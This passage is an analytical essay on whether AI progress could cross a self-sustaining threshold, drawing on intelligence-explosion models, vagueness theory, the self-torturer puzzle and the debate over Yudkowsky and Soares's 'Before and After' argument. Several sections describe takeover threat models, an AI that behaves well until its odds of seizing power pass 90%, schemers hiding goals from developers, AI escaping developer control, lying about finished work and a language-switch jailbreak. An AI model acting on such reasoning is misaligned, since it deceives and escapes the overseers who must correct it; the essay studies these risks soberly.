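Adding researchers usually speeds up progress less than proportionally, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) accounts for this with a parameter $p$, so that each doubling takes $2^{p(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the last. The formula above is the case $p = 1$. With $r = 2$ and an illustrative $p$ of 0.5, the total time rises from 41 months to about 75, but the tipping point stays at $r = 1$.

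### What happens above the threshold

A finite total means that software would become infinitely good by a certain date, which is impossible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The usual view is that the equation fits for a while and then fails. Ord also shows that reaching infinity by a certain date is harder than these models suggest, because the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes would have to shrink towards zero. If every new system takes at least some fixed time to build, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are.

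Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. In the row for $r = 2$, the fifth doubling would take only three months. After that, either training would have to become faster or each new system would have to bring more than one doubling. Progress could still speed up dramatically without capability becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord describes a family of such growth patterns, all faster than exponential. One is $\dot A = A \log A$, in which capability $A$ grows as an exponential of an exponential.

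Software also has physical limits. Forethought's simulation models these limits by subtracting the same amount from $r$ after every doubling, so that $r$ reaches zero at the limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings. From then on progress is no longer self-sustaining and slows down by itself, though it may already have changed a great deal and may still be much faster than today's.

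### Published estimates of $r$

Researchers estimate $r$ from past growth rates. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, $r$ is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. In its first analysis, Forethought judged that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months. If the research effort behind this doubled every nine months (an illustrative figure), $r$ would be 1.5. Forethought concluded that software had probably been improving faster than research effort was growing, which implies that $r$ was above 1.

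Forethought's later simulation uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for $r$, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter. It gives about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over the research. This percentage adds no information beyond the range, because the simulation spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of $r$, and about 58% of the range, measured that way, lies above 1. Someone who considered 0.3 to 2.7 equally plausible could use that range and get about 45%. Forethought describes the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

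Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, gives another set of estimates. The central values for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

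These estimates also have problems that the intervals don't capture. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. Computing power grew quickly during the same years, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the true $r$ lower than estimated. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, which would make the true $r$ higher. And they usually track how much computing power developers need to train a model of a given quality, but the feedback loop depends on how much research the resulting models can do.

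The central estimates suggest that $r$ is above 1, but the evidence is too weak to show which side of the threshold AI research would be on. A process with $r = 3$ or $r = 0.3$ would be easier to place, even with data this poor.

### The compute bottleneck

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that AI researchers need compute, or computing power, to test their ideas. If the stock of chips is fixed, a larger workforce eventually has too few chips for its experiments. Economists often describe such a case with a formula in which labour $L$ and compute $C$ combine into effective research $R$. With equal weights on the two inputs it is

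$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The lower $\rho$ is, the less well one input can replace the other. With $\rho = -0.2$ and both inputs starting at 1, ten times as many researchers would do 2.8 times as much effective research, and a thousand times as many would do about ten times as much. An unlimited number would do only 32 times as much. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure of about 30 for unlimited superintelligent AI researchers. If this is right, the feedback loop must weaken as the workforce grows, and acceleration cannot last.

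A lot could still change despite the bottleneck. At thirty times the present pace, ten years of software progress would take four months. Epoch AI points out, in a passage the post quotes, that nobody has a good estimate of $\rho$. If the value is closer to zero, the limit would be much higher.

Better software may also loosen the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. If developers can learn enough from small models, this gets around the problem. If they can only learn from models close in size to the largest ones, and those keep growing, the compute needed per experiment will grow too, cancelling the gain. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible in that case. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but it is unclear how far this will work for future models.

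### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of $r$ describe a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the present mixture of people and AI already forms a self-sustaining loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up AI progress without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. This doesn't require full automation, and full automation wouldn't guarantee it, because an automated process can still run into diminishing returns.

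Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more research leads to more efficient algorithms, more efficient algorithms lead to more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

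They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one scale. They set the return on research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From past models, they estimate that gaining one ECI point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that is one point better makes research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by about 15%.

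Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to this threshold using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it relies on the staff's own impressions. Even a correct figure for engineers would overstate the gain for research as a whole, which also needs chips.

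The result is reassuring but uncertain. It is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so the latest points may be worth more than 9%. The return of 1 relies partly on data from before coding agents became common. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Companies such as Anthropic, which has started to measure its own acceleration, could supply much of the missing data.

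A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. Once growth is steady in this model, the loop multiplies the progress from outside inputs by $1/(1-k)$, where $k$ is now the strength of the loop. At 9% out of the required 15%, $k$ is 0.6, and progress is two and a half times as fast as without the feedback. At 12%, it would be five times as fast. Neither case is self-sustaining, because progress would fade if the companies stopped adding people and chips.

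Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one. Even if that step became free, training would still cost half as much as before. Or AI might speed up work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, but contribute little to finding better designs. The acceleration would stop once most of the cost came from steps that AI had done little to improve.

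### Speed is a poor guide to the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the problem as one of reproduction, as in an epidemic. His reproduction number is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the share of this gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade.

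The formula does not include the overall speed of research. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that hires more people and buys more chips moves faster but stays on the same side of the threshold. A company can also cross the threshold without a visible jump, because growth just above 1 is slow. The formula for doubling times also implies that a crossing can be hard to see. If the first doubling takes 12 months, three doublings take 34 months at $r = 1.1$, where progress is speeding up, and 39 months at $r = 0.9$, where it is slowing down. Ordinary changes in funding or luck could easily hide that five-month difference.

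Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can be above the threshold when each company alone is below it. Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, but their combined number is 1.1 because each improvement leads to 1.1 others across the two. Nuclear engineers have to plan for the same effect, since two pieces of uranium that are safe apart can start a chain reaction when placed side by side. A company could therefore measure its own loop correctly and still not notice that the industry had crossed the threshold.

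### How far the comparison with the pile goes

AI developers lack most of the advantages that Fermi's team had. Physicists agreed on how the neutron count depended on $k$, but economists disagree about the equation for AI research and about whether compute limits it. No instrument measures the strength of the feedback loop directly, so researchers have to estimate it from surveys, test scores and guesses about spending. Fermi's method also needed the theory, whereas researchers later looked for statistical warning signs of an approaching threshold that could be used when the theory is incomplete.

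Developers could in principle take small steps, and they can withdraw a model that worries them. But the discoveries it has made are hard to take back, especially if other companies know about them.

The analogy with Fermi's reactor is closest for the delayed neutrons. In Burtsev's model, an improvement has to pass through a whole development cycle before it can add to research again. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the cycle takes six months, extra gains grow at most 1.5-fold in six months, however many researchers are at work. Long training runs therefore give people time to notice an acceleration and respond. But developers are working to shorten the cycle, whereas Fermi's team could not have made the delayed neutrons arrive sooner.

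### Tipping points and points of no return

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that an intelligence explosion is uncertain but possible, and that AI may be able to do most AI research within a few years. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their central calculation averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months and nothing else gets in the way, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

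The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that $r$ must eventually fall below 1. The series would reach infinity in less than 19 months, so by month 17 it is already close to the point where the model must fail. The paper carefully works out what would follow if the earlier estimates were right, but it does not independently confirm them, because it uses Epoch AI's figures and two of its authors wrote Forethought's first analysis.

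Chan and colleagues end by warning, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." The start of the explosion would be a tipping point, and it could plausibly also be a point of no return for governments, but a tipping point need not be harmful or irreversible. The nuclear reaction in Chicago Pile-1 became self-sustaining on 2 December 1942, harmed nobody and stopped when the rods went back in. Every nuclear power station crosses the same threshold when it starts up. If AI research became self-sustaining, a government or company that controlled the chips could still stop the acceleration by switching them off, though the new systems and discoveries would remain.

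Whether the window closes depends on how quickly people can act relative to the speed of the process. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law (an illustrative figure) would be too late if it first noticed a 17-month explosion at its start. An agency that already had the authority and technical means to halt AI research in a data centre could act within days. Chan and colleagues similarly urge governments to prepare emergency plans and ways to pause particular kinds of AI work. Such preparations would move the point of no return without changing $r$.

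The explosion could also remove the means of stopping it. Chan and colleagues expect that people who do less of the research would gradually lose the knowledge they need to find and fix problems. AI systems might escape the computers their developers control, or a company or state with a large lead might become too powerful for anyone to restrain. Any of these could make a reversible acceleration irreversible, and they are better reasons than speed alone to fear that the window would close.

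A point of no return doesn't require a tipping point either. A car heading for a wall at a steady speed reaches a point where its worn brakes can no longer stop it in time, though its motion isn't self-reinforcing. At $r = 0.7$, AI progress never becomes self-sustaining and each doubling takes longer than the last, but in the table above it still produces four doublings, a sixteenfold improvement, in under seven years. If people could safely handle only a tenfold improvement by then (an illustrative limit), this slowing progress would still exceed it. Proof that $r$ is below 1 would rule out one kind of runaway acceleration, but it would not show that the trajectory was safe.

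## Whether gradual progress can cross a real boundary

AI developers tend to release models that are slightly better than the ones before, and customers tend to give each new model slightly more to do. Even if no single step makes the difference between safe and unsafe AI, it doesn't follow that there is no boundary between them. The same reasoning would show both that every system after a clearly safe one is safe and that every system before a clearly dangerous one was dangerous, and these conclusions can't both be true.

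### The sorites paradox

Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a collection that isn't a heap into one that is. But anyone who accepts both statements must accept that a million grains are not a heap.

The same argument works for a hypothetical series of AI deployments numbered from 0 to 1,000. In deployment 0, a model can only correct spelling. Each later deployment gives the model slightly more access and slightly less supervision. By deployment 1,000, it runs a country's power grid, banks and nuclear weapons, and nobody can switch it off.

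1. Deployment 0 is safe.
2. For every $n$ below 1,000, if deployment $n$ is safe, then deployment $n+1$ is safe.
3. Therefore, deployment 1,000 is safe.

Deployment 0 is safe and deployment 1,000 obviously isn't, so it can't be entirely true that one step never matters. Ordinary logic takes us further. If $S(n)$ means that deployment $n$ is safe, then

$$S(0)\ \text{and}\ \neg S(1000)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{for some } n,\ S(n)\ \text{and}\ \neg S(n+1)$$

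The first unsafe deployment in the sequence comes right after a safe one, so the boundary lies between the two. This proof works however small the steps are, and it doesn't require a sudden jump in danger.

Many people find it hard to believe that gradual progress can cross a real boundary, because each deployment hardly differs from the one before. These small differences would also make it hard for lawmakers to draw a line. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a forum post from 2022, discusses what a global law against "dangerous AI" should forbid. It lists seven features that could make a system dangerous, including the breadth of its abilities, its computing power and its awareness of its own place in the world, but predicts grey areas rather than exact criteria.

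### Three theories of vagueness

In *Vagueness* (1994), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that words like "heap" have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If he is right, one particular deployment is the last safe one. Which one it is depends on how people use the word "safe", but in too complicated a way for anyone to work out, and slightly different usage would have moved the boundary. Anyone who correctly calls the last safe deployment "safe" is therefore right only by luck, which is not knowledge. In simplified form, Williamson's principle is that people can know deployment $n$ is safe only if deployment $n+1$ is safe too, so if deployment 412 is the last safe one, nobody can know that it is safe. Better tests of the model would not help, because people would still not know exactly where the word "safe" stops applying.

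Supervaluationists, such as the philosopher Kit Fine, think the way people use a vague word leaves several boundaries admissible. Suppose people could reasonably set the limit for "safe" anywhere between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-ten-thousand yearly risk of catastrophe. A deployment with a risk of one in ten million is then safe, because it falls below every admissible limit, and one with a risk of one in a hundred is unsafe, because it exceeds them all. With a risk of one in a hundred thousand, the answer depends on the limit, so "this deployment is safe" is neither true nor false. Supervaluationists still accept that there is a last safe deployment, because every admissible limit produces one. But different limits produce different ones, so no particular deployment is definitely the last.

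Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose "deployment $n$ is safe" is true to degree $1 - n/1000$. On a common rule, each statement of the form "if deployment $n$ is safe, then deployment $n+1$ is safe" is then true to degree 0.999. On this view, the argument is convincing because every step is almost completely true, but the small losses add up over a thousand steps, and the conclusion is completely false. Degrees of truth are not probabilities. Just as a half-open door does not have a 50% chance of being open, a deployment that is safe to degree 0.6 does not necessarily have a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

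These theories have different implications for a regulator deciding on a borderline deployment. If Williamson is right, the deployment is either safe or unsafe, and approving it may be a mistake that nobody can detect, which is a reason to stay well away from the grey area. If the supervaluationists are right, there is no fact for the regulator to get wrong, and any limit within the admissible range will do. If truth comes in degrees, it may make more sense to require more safeguards as "safe" becomes less true than to switch from approval to prohibition at a single point.

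On all these theories, deployment 0 is safe and deployment 1,000 is not. A theory of vagueness has to explain these clear cases, and people are much more certain of them than of the claim that one step never matters. A few philosophers have rejected such clear cases, notably Peter Unger, who argued in 1979 that there are no heaps. Applied to safety, the same reasoning would imply that the spelling checker is unsafe.

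The danger might rise evenly over the series of small steps or mostly at one of them, such as when the model gets permission to copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Knowing that each step is small doesn't tell us which is true, and it certainly doesn't show that the series never goes from safe to unsafe.

### The self-torturer

Each step can look worth taking even when the last one leads somewhere much worse than the start. Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a man who wears a device that constantly sends an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week he may try all the settings, but he must then return to his current one and decide whether to stay there or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000 and can't be reversed.

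Moving up looks like the better choice every week, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But at setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would give it all back to return to 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard decision theory treats such circular preferences as irrational. Quinn thinks they are understandable, and advises the man to choose a reasonable stopping place in advance and keep to it, even though one more move will look just as attractive when he gets there.

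A simple diagnosis is that the weekly cost is too small to notice but not zero. Suppose each move is worth 1 unit of benefit and move number $n$ costs $n/200$ units (illustrative figures). After $n$ moves, the total value is about

$$n - \frac{n^2}{400}$$

The total is highest at setting 200. By setting 400 the man is back where he started, and at 1,000 he is about 1,500 units worse off. Even the last move does only 5 units of harm, so if he can't notice harm below 10 units, he will think every move is harmless.

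This diagnosis clearly works for a poison that builds up in the body, but less clearly for pain. If a pain is only as bad as it feels, and two settings feel exactly the same, it is hard to see how one could be worse than the other. One answer is that the man can tell neighbouring settings apart indirectly. He may notice that 501 feels worse than 450 while 500 does not, which would show that 500 and 501 differ. A company that gradually relaxes its supervision of an AI system is more like the man taking poison, because each step adds risk even if nobody notices.

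Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman accept the man's preferences and locate his mistake in the whole pattern of his choices. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), they point out that many of our projects are vague. Someone writing a book can take today off without endangering it, and the same is true of almost any other day, but if they take every day off, there will be no book. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, such a project permits each day off but requires enough work overall. Similarly, the self-torturer wants a life without terrible pain. He may be free to make any particular move, but he is irrational if he keeps going until the pain ruins his life, even though there need not be any single move at which he went wrong.

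Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's problem does not depend on the sorites paradox. If they are right, decision theory needs a major revision, because judging each choice separately is not enough. Luke Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016) that their argument does not extend to most vague projects and fails even for the self-torturer. If the puzzle is only the sorites paradox in another form, the claim that every move leaves the self-torturer better off is no more reliable than the claim that adding one grain never makes a heap. Whatever solves the sorites paradox would then solve this puzzle too, and decision theory could stay as it is.

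Elson's criticism seems right for projects such as writing a book, where "one more day off never matters" looks like a sorites premise. The self-torturer is a harder case because of the question about unfelt pain. But Quinn's advice is sound either way, because if the man waits for a move that is obviously worse than staying put, he will end up at setting 1,000.

### The Before and After argument

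The self-torturer can try setting 1,000 before he decides how far to go. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI developers can't run a similar test. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung that is.

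They divide AI development into two periods. Before, AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist people's attempts to change its goals. After, there is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, which would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Their argument has four premises:

- Developers test and correct their safety methods Before.
- The methods have to work After.
- The two situations differ in ways that affect whether the methods work.
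- If the methods fail After, nobody gets a second try.

Developers must therefore rely on methods they have never been able to test in the conditions that matter. To conclude that these methods will fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, that people understand AI too poorly to get it right the first time. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, acknowledges that engineers have sometimes succeeded at a first attempt, as with some space probes, but says they did so only because they had strong theories and robust tools.

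The supplement also explains how the two situations differ. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him pretend dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI has less reason to attempt a takeover when it can't succeed.

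A steady increase in an AI system's abilities could produce a sudden change in its behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with goals of its own values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continued good behaviour at 0.9. Trying to take over is the better choice for the system only if its chance of success is above 90%. If that chance rises smoothly from 1% to 99% over ten years, the system will behave well until the chance passes 90%, then try to take over.

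### Whether anyone can locate the change

Nobody disputes that developers have to test on AI that can't yet overpower them, but critics question whether there is a clear division between Before and After. Boaz Barak, who works on AI alignment, objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that the book's view is too "binary". He points out that AI systems acquire different skills at different times, so there will be no single moment when they pass from human to superhuman level. As AI improves, people are also likely to use it to strengthen their defences.

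One commenter asked Barak whether there would ever be AI systems that could take over if they tried. He replied that if AI became deeply integrated into society's infrastructure and all the models suddenly turned malicious together, they could do unlimited damage, quite possibly up to extinction. Barak therefore accepts a clear case at each end of the range. As in the sorites paradox, the lack of a precise moment between them doesn't show that AI can't get from one to the other.

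Like Carlsmith's safety range, the boundary also moves with people's capacity for control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between the capabilities of AI and society's capacity to control it:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

They warn that neither quantity has an agreed unit. A growing gap might still leave an adequate margin, while a constant gap might already be unsafe. They conclude that the formula gives no universal safety threshold.

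### Whether there is more than one try

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argues that people will have more than one chance to get alignment right if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She thinks the book's case requires a sudden jump in capability that it never justifies.

Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), replies that continuous progress provides practice but no second try. He compares the situation to an asteroid discovered late. People already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help them deflect it, but they have only one chance because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, researchers can learn from a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt, but that would give them no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

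In a comment under Harms's post, Collier conceded that she had overstated the jump, but she still thinks the book's argument depends on a large one. She argues that intelligence alone may not be enough for a superintelligence to take over the world. The plans in the book rely heavily on biotechnology, for example, and biologists she has spoken to doubt that an AI could carry them out without many slow experiments. So there may be a wide range of AI systems that are better than human experts but still can't defeat humanity.

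If Collier is right about this range, Before will last longer and people will have more chances to learn during it. But by the authors' definition, a superintelligence that can't take over still belongs to Before. Her point therefore doesn't change the premise that there is no second try After, which is true more or less by definition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), thinks that at the current pace people effectively get only one try, although they are getting many clear warnings before it.

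### What people can learn from weaker systems

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that nobody can learn anything useful from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal by trial and error, but he worried that nothing would force companies to solve the problem before they went ahead.

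Christiano also rejected the comparison between AI training and natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that training can produce goals nobody intended. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison because developers can shape training deliberately. If careful breeders had selected people for friendliness, he expects the results would have held up at least across the present range of human behaviour, and plausibly far beyond it. He accepts that the method might still break down eventually.

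The book's supporters reply that its position is often misunderstood. Harms takes Yudkowsky's view to be that present work is insufficient, not irrelevant. One defender of the book commented on Barak's post, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Another commenter answered that the differences between two situations may not matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

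Safety methods sometimes fail to carry over even between similar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that companies trained their first popular chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users still found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around this training. The example supports the premise that a change of conditions can matter, but it also supports Christiano's view, because the failure killed nobody and developers could learn from it.

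Barak expects many more failures of this kind, and expects them to grow as AI improves. In practice, he says, Bob would first be an intern, then a manager, then a real mayor, and then the governor of a province. There would be a series of Bobs, each more capable than the last, and all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly before any could do anything else perfectly. Barak finds this very unlikely. He thinks that if people fail, it will be because they had many chances and missed them all.

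In the calculation above, the system waited until it had a 90% chance because it valued good behaviour at 0.9. Another system might value it at only 0.05, or might overestimate its own chances. It would then try early and probably fail, and people would notice. But such a warning is itself dangerous. If three systems try to take over with chances of 5%, 10% and 20% (illustrative figures), the probability that all three fail is

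$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \approx 0.68$$

People would get their three lessons, but only after running a 32% risk of takeover. They would do much better to learn from smaller offences, such as lying about finished work, that have no chance of ending in a takeover.

A commenter on Barak's post described how learning could fail even if progress were continuous. Some AI systems may be schemers, which hide their real goals from developers. Suppose schemers above capability $X$ can reliably avoid detection, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher capability $Y$. Researchers can then study only the schemers below $X$, but their methods have to work up to $Y$. The schemers they catch may also differ from the ones they miss.

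The real disagreement seems to be about whether AI systems will learn to hide their intentions long before they can take over. If they become able to take over while they are still bad at hiding, people will see warning signs such as clumsy attempts, and Barak's expectation is reasonable. If they learn to hide much earlier, the warnings will stop while capabilities keep growing. Continuous progress is compatible with both. Researchers might close the gap by reading a model's internal workings, but the supplement points out that this would rely on a theory of AI minds that nobody had tested After, when AI systems are able to take over.

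### How confident anyone can be of failure

The philosopher William MacAskill also reviewed the book and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, criticised its comparison with evolution and what MacAskill saw as its reliance on a sudden jump in capability. One reader thought one of MacAskill's core arguments was that developers can test models in many different environments. As in Bob's case, such tests can reveal only so much, because no safe environment gives the model a real opportunity to take over.

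MacAskill makes a better argument in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If present work is merely insufficient, he asks how anyone can be so sure that nothing else will make up the difference. Developers won't be limited to the methods of 2025. They may have help from AI systems about as capable as people, and may gain time by controlling AI they don't trust, or even making deals with that AI. MacAskill suggests that the risk of an AI takeover is between 1% and 40%, and recommends trying many partial measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

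Another commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that all this will be enough. That is a fair challenge to someone who thinks AI will be safe, but neither MacAskill's range nor Collier's position requires that confidence. Collier rejects only the certainty that everyone dies, and writes that she would agree with a book arguing that the chance is unacceptably high.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that gradual progress can carry AI into conditions where nobody has tested the safety methods, but as their critics point out, this doesn't make failure nearly certain. The likelihood of failure depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and neither side has strong evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

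### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than the other critics in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, while people and institutions remain in control. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, each person's or company's decision to use them, and their spread through society. A new method can appear suddenly, but the later stages depend on how quickly organisations, habits and laws can change.

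Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification as their historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised and trained workers. Early use of generative AI looks similar. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

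They expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The same need for caution explains why self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself.

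Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there will be no particular moment at which AI automates a vast part of the economy. As machines take over some tasks, people will move to others, so the definition of AI that can do all valuable work will keep changing. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They present all this as the most likely outcome rather than a certainty.

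If AI is adopted slowly, the Before and After argument becomes much less urgent. People would discover many failures while AI was still doing limited work under supervision, and could change the rules as they went. For example, regulators introduced new limits on trading after a sudden stock market crash in 2010. But a boundary can exist even if adoption is slow. Modern countries came to depend on electricity gradually, yet a national blackout lasting months would be a catastrophe now and would have mattered little in 1880.

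Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. In 2025, they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Even half that gain would be more than modest, though Anthropic is only one company and makes the tool itself. Software is also a field where the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe are relatively weak, because programmers can test code quickly and cheaply.

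Their claim that the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to AI's impact is also harder to defend. AI companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or banks to adopt it. If this speeds up the development of the next model, the most important early use of AI may involve very few organisations.

The idea that the outside world limits progress still has some support, because AI research needs chips as well as engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that its feedback loop is below the self-sustaining threshold. The claim that AI will take decades to transform the wider economy can't be confirmed in a year or two, but it would become much less plausible if AI took over most of the work in a field such as medicine or law within a few years.

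## What a slippery-slope argument must show

Gradual change can carry a society across a real boundary, but this doesn't show that a particular first step will lead there. A slippery-slope argument is an attempt to show that it would. People use it to oppose a first step, which may be harmless or even good in itself, on the grounds that it would lead through further steps to a bad outcome. Such arguments have been made against abortion, gun registration and identity cards. Logic textbooks usually list them as fallacies, though some concede that a few are sound.

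A warning about consequences is a slippery-slope argument only if the bad outcome depends on a further decision that people could refuse to make. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) compares two objections to legalizing cannabis. One, that more people would get lung disease, is an ordinary prediction. The other, that attitudes to harder drugs would soften until heroin became legal too, is a slippery-slope argument because people could still refuse to legalize heroin.

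### Logical, causal and precedent forms

The logical form of the argument is that anyone who accepts the first step has no good reason to refuse the last. *The Logical Link Between Voluntary and Non-Voluntary Euthanasia* (2022) discusses an example from medical ethics. Euthanasia is voluntary when a doctor ends the life of a patient who asks for it, and non-voluntary when the patient, such as a newborn or someone in a coma, can't express a wish. Supporters often justify voluntary euthanasia by appealing to both respect for the patient's choice and beneficence, the principle that doctors should do what is good for their patients. The slippery-slope argument is that beneficence then justifies non-voluntary euthanasia too.

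The reasoning is that a doctor who respects professional standards agrees to a request for euthanasia only after judging that death would be better for the patient than going on living. The doctor could make the same judgement about a patient in a coma. One answer is that euthanasia is justified only if there is both a judgement and a request. Opponents may reply that a patient who can't choose has no choice for the doctor to override. This dispute is about moral principles, so no survey of what doctors do could settle it.

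In another version of the logical form, the arguer accepts that the first and last steps differ but claims that no two neighbouring steps do. This is the sorites paradox again, and it has the same weakness. A speed limit of 28 or 32 mph might save as many lives as one of 30, but that doesn't justify a limit of 100.

The causal form of the argument predicts that people will continue from the first step to the last, even though they may have a good reason to stop. Lewis (2007), in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, calls this the empirical form and considers it the most credible slippery-slope argument against legal euthanasia. Showing that the first and last steps differ morally doesn't refute it, because people may ignore the difference. Conversely, a country could accept the first step and refuse the last forever without having a consistent reason.

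Courts connect the two forms, because they have to treat like cases alike. In 1989 the US Supreme Court heard the case of Gregory Lee Johnson, whom a Texas court had convicted for burning an American flag at a political demonstration. Justice William Brennan wrote that allowing such a conviction would lead into "territory having no discernible or defensible boundaries". He asked whether the government could also forbid people to burn state flags, or copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution.

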